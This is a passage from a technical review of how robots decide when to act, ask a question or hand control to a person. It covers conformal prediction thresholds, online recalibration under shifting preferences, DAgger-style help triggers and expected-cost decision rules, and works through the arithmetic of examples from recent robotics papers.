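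### An average over all cases

Coverage of 90% is an average over all instructions, and it can be much lower for some kinds. Suppose 80 of 100 instructions are clear and 20 are ambiguous. A robot that keeps the right option in all the clear cases and half the ambiguous ones reaches 90% overall, but its coverage is only 50% for ambiguous instructions, where the user most needs it to ask.

One of Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials shows how this can happen. The robot was told to "Put the soda in the drawer", but there were two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it. Only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it" passed the threshold, so the robot acted without asking. The user happened to want that, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the missing question to the language model's bias towards top drawers. Someone who keeps their drinks in the middle drawer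 could get the wrong result every time, and the robot could still meet its overall target.

Engineers can get a guarantee for one kind of case by calibrating on that kind alone. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for software that rewrites the instructions given to a robot's policy, sometimes making the robot do worse. It takes the m calibration cases in which rewriting did harm and sets the threshold at the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores, where α is the accepted error rate. At most a share α of harmful rewrites then get past the threshold, however rare they are. This requires more calibration data, since only the harmful cases count towards m.

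The same idea is harder to apply to ambiguous instructions, because the robot doesn't know in advance which instructions are ambiguous. It could calculate one threshold from clear cases and another from ambiguous ones, and always use whichever keeps more options. That would protect both kinds of instruction, but the robot would ask more questions about instructions that were already clear.

Yuan and colleagues checked coverage separately for clear instructions, ambiguous ones and tasks beyond the policy's ability, and report that their method reached its 85% target. These separate measurements are better evidence than a single average, but they don't guarantee coverage for each kind, and the test included only 20 ambiguous instructions. If the robot covered 17 of those 20 (85%), the true rate could plausibly be between 62% and 97%.

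The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but a real robot has only one. With 19 cases and a 90% target, about 8% of calibration sets would give a threshold that covers less than 80% of new cases. With 80 cases, the number Yuan and colleagues used, the true coverage would differ from 85% by more than four percentage points about one time in three.

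Ren and colleagues correct for this by choosing a stricter threshold, to be 99% sure that their particular calibration set delivers the target. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, that means calibrating as if the target were about 89%. The correction makes the guarantee usable for a robot that is calibrated only once, but the robot asks some extra questions.

### When the model is poor

The ranking argument holds for any model, so even a useless one can have perfect coverage. If it gives every option the same confidence, every option passes the threshold and the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. Planning success on the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. They did not run this version on the physical robot.

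A coverage figure is not very informative without the size of the prediction sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which software has to recognise which of 22 assembly actions is under way. One version reached 96.5% coverage against a target of 93%, but its prediction sets contained 21 actions on average. Setting a separate threshold for each action reduced the average to 17, which is still far too many to put in a question.

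Engineers have to improve the confidences themselves to reduce the number of questions. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning is, then score the options under each meaning. This gave them the best balance between coverage and the number of questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step worked less well, and in some tests it made the robot ask a question in close to 100% of cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the weakest-step score but fine-tunes the language model to work better with conformal prediction.

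The most discouraging results come from Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*. They first repeated the KnowNo experiment on its original 300 kitchen tasks, using GPT-3.5, and got similar results to Ren and colleagues, with a help rate of 80% and a success rate of 79%. They then wrote 1,000 harder pairs of instructions, each with an ambiguous version ("pour it into a mug") and a clear one ("pour it into a ceramic mug").

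KnowNo and two other conformal methods were calibrated on 100 of the new instructions and tested on 800. In most set-ups, the robot would have asked for help almost always or almost never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Even the best combination of method and model produced a larger prediction set for the ambiguous instruction than for the unambiguous one in only 44% of pairs. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually captured the user's intention more often than the conformal methods did.

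These results are consistent with the theorem. Ivanova and colleagues checked whether the remaining options contained keywords from the user's intention, whereas Ren and colleagues measured the success rate. Also, no threshold can restore an option that the language model never proposed. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may separate the pairs better. But the experiment shows that success on short instructions about three or four objects doesn't guarantee success in a full kitchen.

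Ivanova and colleagues want the robot to ask which mug the user prefers, but not which appliance to use for toasting bread. KnowNo asks whenever two options remain, even if most people would find the question silly. Better confidence estimates would not solve this problem.

### From the right option to a finished task

Conformal prediction only ensures that the right option usually stays in the set. Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee of task success by explicitly assuming that the helper picks the right option when asked and that the robot can carry it out. They also assumed correct answers in their experiments, and wrong answers would lower the success rate.

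The assumption about execution failed for the kitchen robot. It had the right plan in 87% of trials, above its 85% target, but finished only 76% of the tasks because its arm carried out about 86% of its actions successfully. Yuan and colleagues' check of predicted outcomes loosens this assumption, but their guarantee then depends on accurate descriptions of those outcomes.

KnowNo also relies on an accurate list of the objects in view. In the sorting task, the object detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues stopped putting such items on the table together. That is reasonable in a study of planning, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover tables where such items appear together.

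A robot can avoid depending on the helper by undoing its own choices. In *CPNav*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object, such as a chair. They scored each of 500 calibration searches by its weakest step and, like Ren and colleagues, corrected for using a single calibration set. When no direction passes the threshold, the robot turns back and tries another branch. In only 24 test searches on the physical robot, the success rate was 24.9% higher in relative terms with calibration than without it.

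The guarantee is only that a good route will remain among the options, not that the robot will take it. Chen and colleagues accepted an error rate of 30% in simulation and 45% on the physical robot. They also calibrated the physical robot in a simulator, so its guarantee holds only if simulated and real searches are exchangeable. A robot can recover from entering a wrong corridor by turning back, but this doesn't work for mistakes such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

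In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold based on whether the robot finishes the task. At each step, the robot looks up similar demonstrations, and a small network predicts how far the robot's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted gap exceeds the threshold, the expert acts instead. The researchers test each candidate threshold by running complete tasks, including the expert's help, and counting the failures.

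A threshold passes if the robot fails so rarely in testing that the result would be very unlikely at the highest failure rate the user will accept. Suppose that limit is 20%, and the engineer tests ten thresholds with 100 runs each. To keep the total chance of passing any bad threshold below 10%, the engineer keeps the chance of wrongly passing each one below 1%. If the true failure rate were 20%, the chance of ten or fewer failures would be 0.6%, and the chance of eleven or fewer would be 1.3%. A threshold therefore passes only if it produces at most ten failures. Among those that pass, the engineer picks the one with the fewest requests for help.

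Liu and colleagues tested three VLAs on four suites of simulated household tasks. They met the target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of VLA and suite, and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. The targets were modest, at 35% to 40% for long tasks. With one VLA, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, with the expert acting at 49% of decision points. The same amount of help at random moments raised success to only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time.

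The helper's mistakes and the arm's failures both count in the calibration runs, so this approach doesn't require the helper to always be right. It does require the helper to perform as well in use as during calibration. Liu and colleagues' "expert" was another trained policy, which, unlike a person, doesn't get bored or distracted when the robot asks it for help at half of all decision points. The calibration also takes many runs. Testing ten thresholds on 100 tasks would require 1,000 complete runs, and Liu and colleagues repeat the calibration whenever they add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored demonstrations.

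## Keeping the uncertainty estimate valid as people and tasks change

Conformal calibration assumes that new cases come from the same source as the ones used for calibration. In a home, that stops being true fairly soon. Someone moves the furniture, the owner starts keeping cups on the lower shelf, or an engineer retrains the policy on last month's corrections. After any of these changes, the robot may rule out the right option far more often than its threshold was meant to allow.

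### How a threshold goes stale

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used for calibration and those the robot now meets. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors among the causes that weaken conformal thresholds on a two-armed robot. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses changes in the environment by training and calibrating a VLA's failure detector on deliberately altered scenes. This improved detection, but it may still get worse when the robot meets a kind of change that the altered scenes didn't include.

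A change of mind is harder to detect because the scene can look exactly as it did before. The same cup may be on the same table, but the person now wants it put somewhere else. A score that measures how unfamiliar the camera images are will stay low.

Retraining the network changes its confidences. In the microwave example, if the retrained network's confidence in the metal bowl fell from 0.41 to below the threshold of 0.21, the robot would stop asking which bowl the user meant, even though the instruction would be just as ambiguous. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states formally that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data.

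### Updating the interval after each answer

*Online conformal prediction* keeps adjusting the threshold while the system is in use. For a robot that outputs movements, the prediction set is an interval around the planned movement, such as 3 cm either side of where the gripper is about to go. The software widens the interval when the expert's action falls outside it and narrows it slightly when the action falls inside.

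The standard version needs to see the expert's action at every step, which would leave the robot with nothing to do on its own. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, therefore developed *intermittent quantile tracking*, which uses whatever feedback arrives:

q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α) if the person gives feedback, and no change otherwise

Here q is the width of the interval on one side, γ sets the size of the adjustments, and p is the chance of getting feedback at that step. err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and α is the miss rate the engineer will accept.

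With γ = 0.01, p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, γ/p is 0.05, so a miss widens the interval by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the width settles where about one in ten of the observed actions is a miss. Dividing γ by p makes up for the steps without feedback, so if the person responds a fifth of the time, each response counts five times as much.

The method doesn't assume exchangeability, so in principle it can cope with a new kitchen, a new preference or a new policy. But it has to make mistakes before it adapts, because the interval widens only after a miss.

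The size of each adjustment, called the step size, strongly affects both coverage and interval width. Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon share prices, with the true price revealed 10% of the time and a coverage target of 90%. With a simple forecasting model, the largest of three step sizes gave 94% coverage and an average interval width of 425. The middle one gave 90% coverage with a width of 47, and the smallest gave 88% with a width of 17. When they combined the smallest step size with a transformer network, coverage was only 81%, and the longest run of misses averaged 89 time steps.

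### What the coverage bound guarantees

Let B be the largest possible error and T the number of steps. If γ and p stay constant, Zhao and colleagues' bound becomes

|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT).

With B = 1 and the figures above, the right-hand side is 105/T, so the bound doesn't limit the miss rate during the first 105 steps. It guarantees a miss rate within five percentage points of the target only after 2,100 steps.

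This can't hold in every run, although the paper's proposition is worded as if it does. If the person gives no feedback during a run, the interval never changes, however wrong it is. At p = 0.2, about 1% of runs have no feedback in the first 20 steps. The proof in Appendix C averages over the random arrival of feedback while treating the robot's errors as fixed, but later errors depend on earlier feedback through the width of the interval. The argument supports only a bound on the expected miss rate, averaged over possible runs. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) explicitly defines coverage under intermittent feedback this way.

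The effects of chance in the timing of feedback average out over very long runs, but robots often work in short ones. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, each deployment episode had two attempts of at most 100 steps, after which the software reset the interval to its starting width. At 200 steps, the illustrative settings above would still allow an expected miss rate of 62%. The researchers made larger adjustments to the interval, scaled to recent errors. They acknowledge that a long-run guarantee doesn't fit typical deployments, so their support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

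### ConformalDAgger

Zhao and colleagues combined the tracker with DAgger. In their version, ConformalDAgger, the robot asks an expert for help when its interval grows wider than a set limit. The expert can also step in unprompted. Either way, the expert's action updates the interval immediately and goes into the data for the next retraining.

In simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place where an expert wanted it. The expert gave unprompted feedback at 20% of steps, and the goal moved partway through a series of 15 episodes. Under ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert intervention rose from about 20% to about 60% in the episode when the goal moved. When ensemble disagreement triggered the requests for help instead, the share stayed near 30%. All the copies in an ensemble learned the old goal, so they can agree on the wrong destination.

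The extra help let the robot learn the new goal faster. The ensemble, with an interval of three standard deviations, had a miss rate that peaked at 100% and settled around 40%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled around 20%, which is still twice the rate that Zhao and colleagues aimed for in their share-price and hardware tests.

The methods performed similarly when the expert's goal stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed. ConformalDAgger's advantage appeared only when what the person wanted changed. More feedback wasn't always better. With a fixed goal and feedback on at least half of all steps, the hits shrank ConformalDAgger's intervals too far, and they missed more often than they should have.

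The coverage bound applies to the interval, but an engineer still has to choose how wide the interval can get before the robot asks for help. Zhao and colleagues tuned this limit by hand to 0.06. At 0.03, the robot needed help 70% to 80% of the time before anything had changed, and at 0.18 or more it could fail to flag high uncertainty. Neither the bound nor the experiments show what rate of failed tasks to expect at a given limit.

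They then tested a physical arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A person gave 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line, and later switched to a zigzag. Halfway through a zigzag attempt, the interval became wide enough for the robot to start asking for help. Over the deployment, it requested help for up to about 35 time steps, many more than when the person kept wiping straight. After retraining, the arm made a more distinct zigzag than it did with two of the three comparison methods.

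This was one deliberate change of strategy on one task. The comparison is also a little unfair to ensembles, because the "ensemble" on the real robot was three samples from a single policy, not separately trained copies.

### When people step in because the robot is wrong

Intermittent quantile tracking requires a known value of p, the probability that the person gives feedback, and ConformalDAgger assumes that people always reply when asked. In the whiteboard test, the interface prompted the person at random 20% of the time, which made p known but meant that the person did not choose when to step in.

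People differ and change over time. In *I3L* (2026), three operators helped a robot hang mugs over three rounds of corrections. One operator's cumulative share of control fell from 34.6% to 19.9%, while another's fell only from 16.4% to 14.7%. If people reply less often than the software predicts, but equally often after hits and misses, the interval adapts more slowly.

A bias appears when the chance of feedback depends on whether the robot is wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives a reason to expect this dependence, because the eight people who supervised a simulated robot in training tended to take over when its progress had stalled.

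Suppose a person gives feedback after a share a of misses and a share b of hits, while the software assumes one constant p. The interval stops growing or shrinking, on average, when the true miss rate m satisfies

m/(1 − m) = (b/a) × α/(1 − α).

For a target of 10%, this gives:

| Feedback after a miss | Feedback after a hit | Where the true miss rate settles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
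| 10% | 50% | 36% |

In the second case, the person steps in mainly when something goes wrong. Misses are then over-represented in the software's data, so the interval becomes too wide and the robot asks needless questions. In the third case, the person approves good movements but usually overlooks bad ones, perhaps because a cup in the wrong bin looks much like a cup in the right one. The robot then becomes overconfident about the mistakes the person doesn't notice.

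One remedy is to calibrate only on answers to questions asked at random times. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must either act or ask at each step and gets no feedback on whether its actions were right. It asks with a fixed probability and updates its threshold only from the answers. Because the timing is random, it can't depend on whether the system is making a mistake. For T decisions, the theory calls for asking in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 decisions and 1% of a million.

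Expected coverage then falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing the moments more cleverly can't improve the worst case. However, they tested classifiers, not robots. An owner may resent being asked about cups that the robot was clearly about to put in the right place, and if the owner starts ignoring those questions, the bias can come back.

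### A changed mind or an unreliable helper

The expert in Zhao and colleagues' simulation always gave the best action for the current goal, but people are less dependable. In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

The tracker can't distinguish a bad correction from a new preference. It records only whether the person's action fell outside the interval, and either a deliberate zigzag or an unsteady hand can cause that. In the whiteboard test, the robot's uncertainty rose somewhat even with a person who kept wiping in straight lines, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to noise in the hand-controlled movements. The uncertainty stayed below the limit for asking, but a shakier helper could have pushed it over.

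If a share f of the feedback is wrong, the software records some hits as misses and some misses as hits. The interval settles where the *recorded* miss rate is α, which makes the true miss rate (α − f)/(1 − 2f). With α = 10% and f = 5%, the true rate is 5.6%, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. Once f exceeds 10%, the software would record more than 10% misses even if the interval contained every possible action, so it would keep widening the interval. The robot would end up constantly asking its least reliable helper for help, and each answer would go into the training data.

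*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) reports the same pattern in an image classifier, whose prediction sets grew as more of the feedback was wrong. One of the paper's two remedies is to ignore any miss reported while the threshold is above the highest possible score. The prediction set then includes every option, so the report must be false. This stops the runaway growth, and it restored the target coverage in the experiments. It would help a robot less, because by the time the interval covers every possible movement, the robot is already asking constantly.

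*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in machine learning generally, where a detector that monitors only error rates can fail to distinguish corrupted data from a real change. Telling them apart takes further evidence, and researchers have tried several kinds.

The most direct attempt in robotics is *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot helps a person cook one of 30 known recipes. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks each against the recipes. If no subset fits any recipe, it infers that the person has switched recipes, then works out which earlier steps are still useful. In simulation, it recognised new goals faster than an earlier method, including when the simulated cook made a mistake at 10% of steps.

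Ghose and colleagues measured how soon the robot found the right recipe, but not how often a cook's mistake made it infer a switch that hadn't happened. In their test on a physical robot, the only cook was a researcher, who switched from a smoothie to a parfait and made no mistakes. The method also needs a complete list of goals, such as the recipes in a cookbook, and most households have no such list.

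Other methods cover part of the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models what a person was paying attention to separately from what they want, so the robot need not mistake carelessness in a demonstration for a preference. But it assumes that the preference stays the same. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier approach that gives less weight to corrections that the robot's current hypotheses explain badly. This protects the robot from erratic input but would also make it slow to learn a preference that its hypotheses don't include.

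Software outside robotics detects changes in preference from sustained evidence or explicit statements. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, changes a reader's profile only after sustained and consistent evidence, and limits how much the profile can change in one round. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to check a shopper's comments for phrases such as "changed my mind about". A robot could combine both ideas by waiting for several corrections in the same direction and then asking, "Should I wipe in a zigzag from now on?" It would still accept corrections from someone who is consistently mistaken, which is why some systems also estimate each helper's accuracy.

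### Recalibrating after retraining

Engineers know when they retrain a policy, so they can plan for the shift this causes. The corrections that people have just given are an obvious but poor source of new calibration data. The new policy has learned from them, so it will probably do better on them than on fresh cases. They also come mostly from moments when the robot asked or the person stepped in, which aren't typical. *Careful Judge* (2026) identifies both problems in AI systems that share decisions with people. Choosing which cases to ask about shifts the data, and updating the model shifts it again.

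Some methods reuse old calibration data by giving more weight to situations that the new policy reaches more often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on this idea, starting from a policy already known to be safe. It notes that the weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, such as camera images. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that weighting each case separately doesn't fully account for a loop in which each policy depends on the data that earlier policies collected.

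In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) recalibrate in every round and add a margin for the next update. Their main example is a car passing a pedestrian who reacts to how it drives. The engineer runs the current policy many times, records how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path, and calibrates a safety radius from these distances. The margin is the largest change in the car's controls multiplied by a bound on how strongly pedestrians react to it. If the calibrated radius is 0.8 m, the controls change by at most 0.4 m/s², and pedestrians move at most 0.5 m per m/s² of change, the new radius is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 m.

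The new policy therefore has a guarantee before anyone has tested it, provided that the first policy was safe and the bound on people's reactions is correct. An engineer would struggle to find such a bound for a family living with a retrained VLA. The calibration also needs a lot of data. For a 10% error rate and 95% confidence in each round's calibration, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula requires at least 150 runs of every new policy, whereas Zhao and colleagues' whiteboard robot retrained after 25 runs.

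Some recent systems don't reset the threshold after retraining. In *EqC*, a robot-learning method from Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), a robot calls an expert when its uncertainty score stays above a threshold for several planning steps in a row, and it retrains on the expert's recoveries after each round. The published algorithm takes a fixed threshold as input and uses it in every round, although retraining also changes the network that produces the score. The robot may well call for help less often in later rounds, but this could be because the policy has improved or because its scores have fallen without a drop in failures.

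## Choosing between acting, asking and handing over control

A calibrated threshold controls how often the robot rules out the right option. It doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, or how much of someone's time preventing it would take. A robot with an 88% chance of success should probably go ahead if it is sorting socks, but not if it is carrying a pan of hot oil.

### Comparing expected costs

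Suppose a robot acting alone fails 12% of the time, and each failure takes its owner 50 minutes to clean up. Answering a question from the robot takes 2 minutes and cuts the failure rate to 3%. Taking control requires 10 minutes and cuts it to 1%. The owner could use any other unit instead of minutes.

| Choice | Cost of help | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | 0.12 × 50 = 6 | 6 |
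| Ask a question | 2 | 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Hand over control | 10 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 10.5 |

Asking reduces the expected penalty from failures by 4.5 but adds a penalty of 2. A takeover reduces it by 5.5 but adds 10, so it is worse than getting no help. With these rates, the robot should act alone if the penalty for a failure is less than about 22, ask if it is between 22 and 400, and hand over control if it is more than 400.

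The result also depends on how good the answers are. With a penalty of 50 for failure, asking is worthwhile only if it brings the failure rate below 8%. If a hurried helper's answers leave the robot failing 9% of the time, the total expected penalty is 6.5, compared with 6 without asking, so the robot would do better not to ask.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, build wrong answers into the rule. Their simulated robot has just failed, for example by dropping an object, and must work out why before it tries again. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The helper names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot relies on its own diagnosis, which is right with probability p. The expected costs are:

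- acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p
- asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

These are equal at p ≈ 0.59, so the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less reliable than that. With a perfect helper, asking would always incur a loss of 4, and the threshold would be 0.70. A robot that is right 65% of the time should ask a perfect helper but not this one. The penalty for each question affects the threshold even more. At a penalty of 6 the threshold drops to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

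Language models don't seem to apply this rule when a prompt states the penalties. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models and found that a fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question didn't affect how often they asked. The models' stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. Prompt layout had more effect. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the start cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's confidence.

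The robot may also be able to find the answer without asking anyone. When a robot dropped an object, a classifier that read its force sensors identified the cause 99% of the time, while the best camera-based classifier did so 55% of the time. This gap was partly by design, since the simulated causes, such as a heavier object or a weaker grip, could not be seen. But when the researchers gave the language models the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause, which none had done from images. Reading a sensor takes none of the helper's time, so it makes sense to try it before asking.

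*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same reasoning to instructions and adds the option of refusing. The operator fills in a table of penalties. Derner sets the penalty at 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. With these values, if an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should act when the chance that it is clear exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. If it is either clear or unsafe, the chance must exceed 18/19, or about 95%. The thresholds are calculated from the penalties, so an operator who changes a penalty doesn't have to tune them by hand.

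Derner tested this on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, the software's average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a prompt that stated the penalties. The software carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In settings it had not been fitted to, its penalty was significantly lower in about half the comparisons and never significantly higher.

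A cost rule needs finely graded probabilities. One way to get a probability is to run the model ten times and count the votes, but the votes are often unanimous. Every unanimous vote gets the same probability, and if that is below the threshold, the robot never acts, however clear the instruction. This happened in two of Derner's six model configurations when the software used votes alone. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem but required eleven model runs per decision.

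### What each trigger demands of people

Most robots that learn from corrections use a simple trigger, rather than a table of penalties, to decide when to ask for help or hand over control. The choice of trigger determines how much work people do.

Human-gated help requires a person to watch constantly, but the takeovers show when the robot should have asked for help. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much an ensemble of policies disagreed each time a person took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it was below. A period of close supervision could therefore provide the threshold for a robot that later asks on its own. If the supervisors tend to react late, though, the threshold will probably be too high.

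People's attention also varies. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) uses a cost rule that includes the person's tendency to override the robot. An attentive person takes over for a smaller expected benefit than an inattentive one.

If a robot uses disagreement among an ensemble of policies to decide when to act, a person doesn't have to watch it. But the original method still requires an expert to supply an action at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out. This is because *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the robot act only if the policies agree with each other and their average action is close to the expert's. A robot that works without an expert can check only the disagreement.

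Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly acts in one way. If the demonstrators used both bins, policies trained on their data may disagree when either bin is acceptable.

Handovers themselves take time, because the helper has to stop other work and understand the scene before acting. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compares ten takeovers of two actions each with two takeovers of ten. The person performs 20 actions either way, but switches in or out of control 20 times in the first case and 4 times in the second. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the first case takes as long as 120 actions and the second as long as 40.

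LazyDAgger reduces switching between robot and human control by using separate thresholds for starting and ending help. The robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ a lot from the person's. While the person is steering, the robot can measure this difference directly, and it takes back control only when the difference is much smaller.

A physical robot using LazyDAgger's rule smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric successfully in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 using SafeDAgger, an earlier method that uses one threshold for both decisions. LazyDAgger cut control switches from 53 to 21, although the person performed 43 actions instead of 34. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't ask for help although its action was far from what the person would have done.

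ThriftyDAgger, from the same group, lets the user set a budget for how often the robot asks for help. With a budget of 1% of time steps, the robot asks when its score for either unfamiliarity or risk is higher than 99% of the values recorded so far for that score. The 1% applies to each score separately, so the total can approach 2%. In a simulated task of putting a ring over a peg, the two scores triggered requests on 1.15% and 0.79% of steps.

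The budget limits how often the robot calls for help, but not how long the person then stays in control. During training on the ring task, people performed about 44 actions per successful episode and the robot performed 60. With human-gated help, people performed 20. The extra work produced a better policy, which later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the policy trained with human-gated help.

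Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. These are the averages per session:

| Trigger | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |
| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | 198 | no time to play | 5.1 |

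When participants had to watch three robots themselves, it took all their attention, and they still got less done than with ThriftyDAgger, which left them free to play a game. But a budget for how often a robot can ask for help doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. A robot that asks about the most worrying 1% of situations will ask too often if it rarely fails and too seldom if it fails often.

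A robot can also learn when to ask for help if it is penalized for asking during training. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) used this method to train a robot to navigate simulated buildings. On its own, the robot reached its goal 52% of the time. With help and no penalty for asking, it succeeded 96% of the time, but the helper made 71% of the moves. A moderate penalty reduced the helper's share to 30% and success to 91%, so the robot kept most of the benefit with less than half the help. A high penalty reduced them to 13% and 62%. The simulated helper was a route planner that always knew the shortest path, so a real person's help would probably be less useful. However, in a small test with one real person who knew the building, the robot succeeded 93% of the time, with the person making 23% of the moves.

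Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small network to decide at each step whether a robot needs help. The robot is controlled by a VLA that outputs movements as tokens, and the network reads four measures of uncertainty for each token, in order. One version learned from a person's judgment, at every step, of whether the planned movement would advance the task. Another learned only from whether each attempt succeeded, which is much easier to record.

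On familiar tasks in a toy kitchen, the step-trained version detected 78% of the steps that needed help, compared with 19% for the attempt-trained version. Karli and colleagues also tried a conformal threshold on average token uncertainty, set to miss at most 20% of such steps. It detected 82%, meeting that target, but two-thirds of its alarms were false.

The step-trained version also called for help earlier in failed attempts, at step 5.6 on average instead of 7.9, but it interrupted successful attempts more often, 0.71 times each instead of 0.12. If each question carries a penalty of 2 and each failure a penalty of 50, the extra interruptions add about 1.2 to the penalty for each successful attempt, which is worthwhile if they prevent enough failures. Karli and colleagues measured when the robot would call for help, but not whether a person could then save the attempt. When the objects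 were new or in different places, the step-trained version caught only 43% of the steps that needed help.

### Uncertainty-aware policy steering

Most of the triggers above lead to only one kind of human help, a takeover. Yuan and colleagues' cup-sorting robot chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a takeover. It uses *uncertainty-aware policy steering* (UPS), a method they presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

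The policy plans only a short burst of movement at a time, and after one burst, an arm heading for the left bin looks much like one heading for the right. UPS therefore runs the policy inside the world model. The policy proposes a burst, the world model predicts the resulting camera images, and the policy plans its next burst from the last predicted image. This repeats until the end of a phase, such as grasping or placing.

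After ten such runs, the software merges outcome descriptions that mean the same thing, so the vision-language model may have only three options to score: "left bin", "right bin" and "none of the above".

Asking the model directly made it overconfident, which is why Yuan and colleagues have it score the options separately under each possible intent. The software combines the results:

P(option) = sum over intents of P(option, given the intent) × P(intent, given the instruction)

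In the example of the "dominant-hand side hole", all ten runs put the block in the right-hand hole. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a right-handed user and 0.4 to a left-handed one. None of the runs suits a left-handed user, so the right-hand hole gets 0.6 and "none of the above" gets 0.4. With a calibrated cut-off of 0.3, both options remain, so the robot asks which hand the user prefers. If the answer is "left", only "none of the above" should remain when the model scores the options again, and the robot requests a takeover. The robot thus asks a question before requesting a takeover, which demands more of the user. The cost rule would usually recommend the same order.

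KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses, which Yuan and colleagues call unrealistic. The options in UPS describe movements that the policy has just proposed, so they leave out any outcome the policy never produces. But the world model's predicted images have to match what will happen. Results were slightly below target when inserting a block and in simulation, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the world model's trouble with precise contact.

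For each physical task, they trained the policy on 100 demonstrations, some for the left-hand target and some for the right. The world model learned from those and 250 of the policy's own attempts. They then ran 40 trials, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones, and measured the average share of time steps that needed human input:

| Task | UPS | Person watches and takes over | Ensemble disagreement |
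|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block in a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
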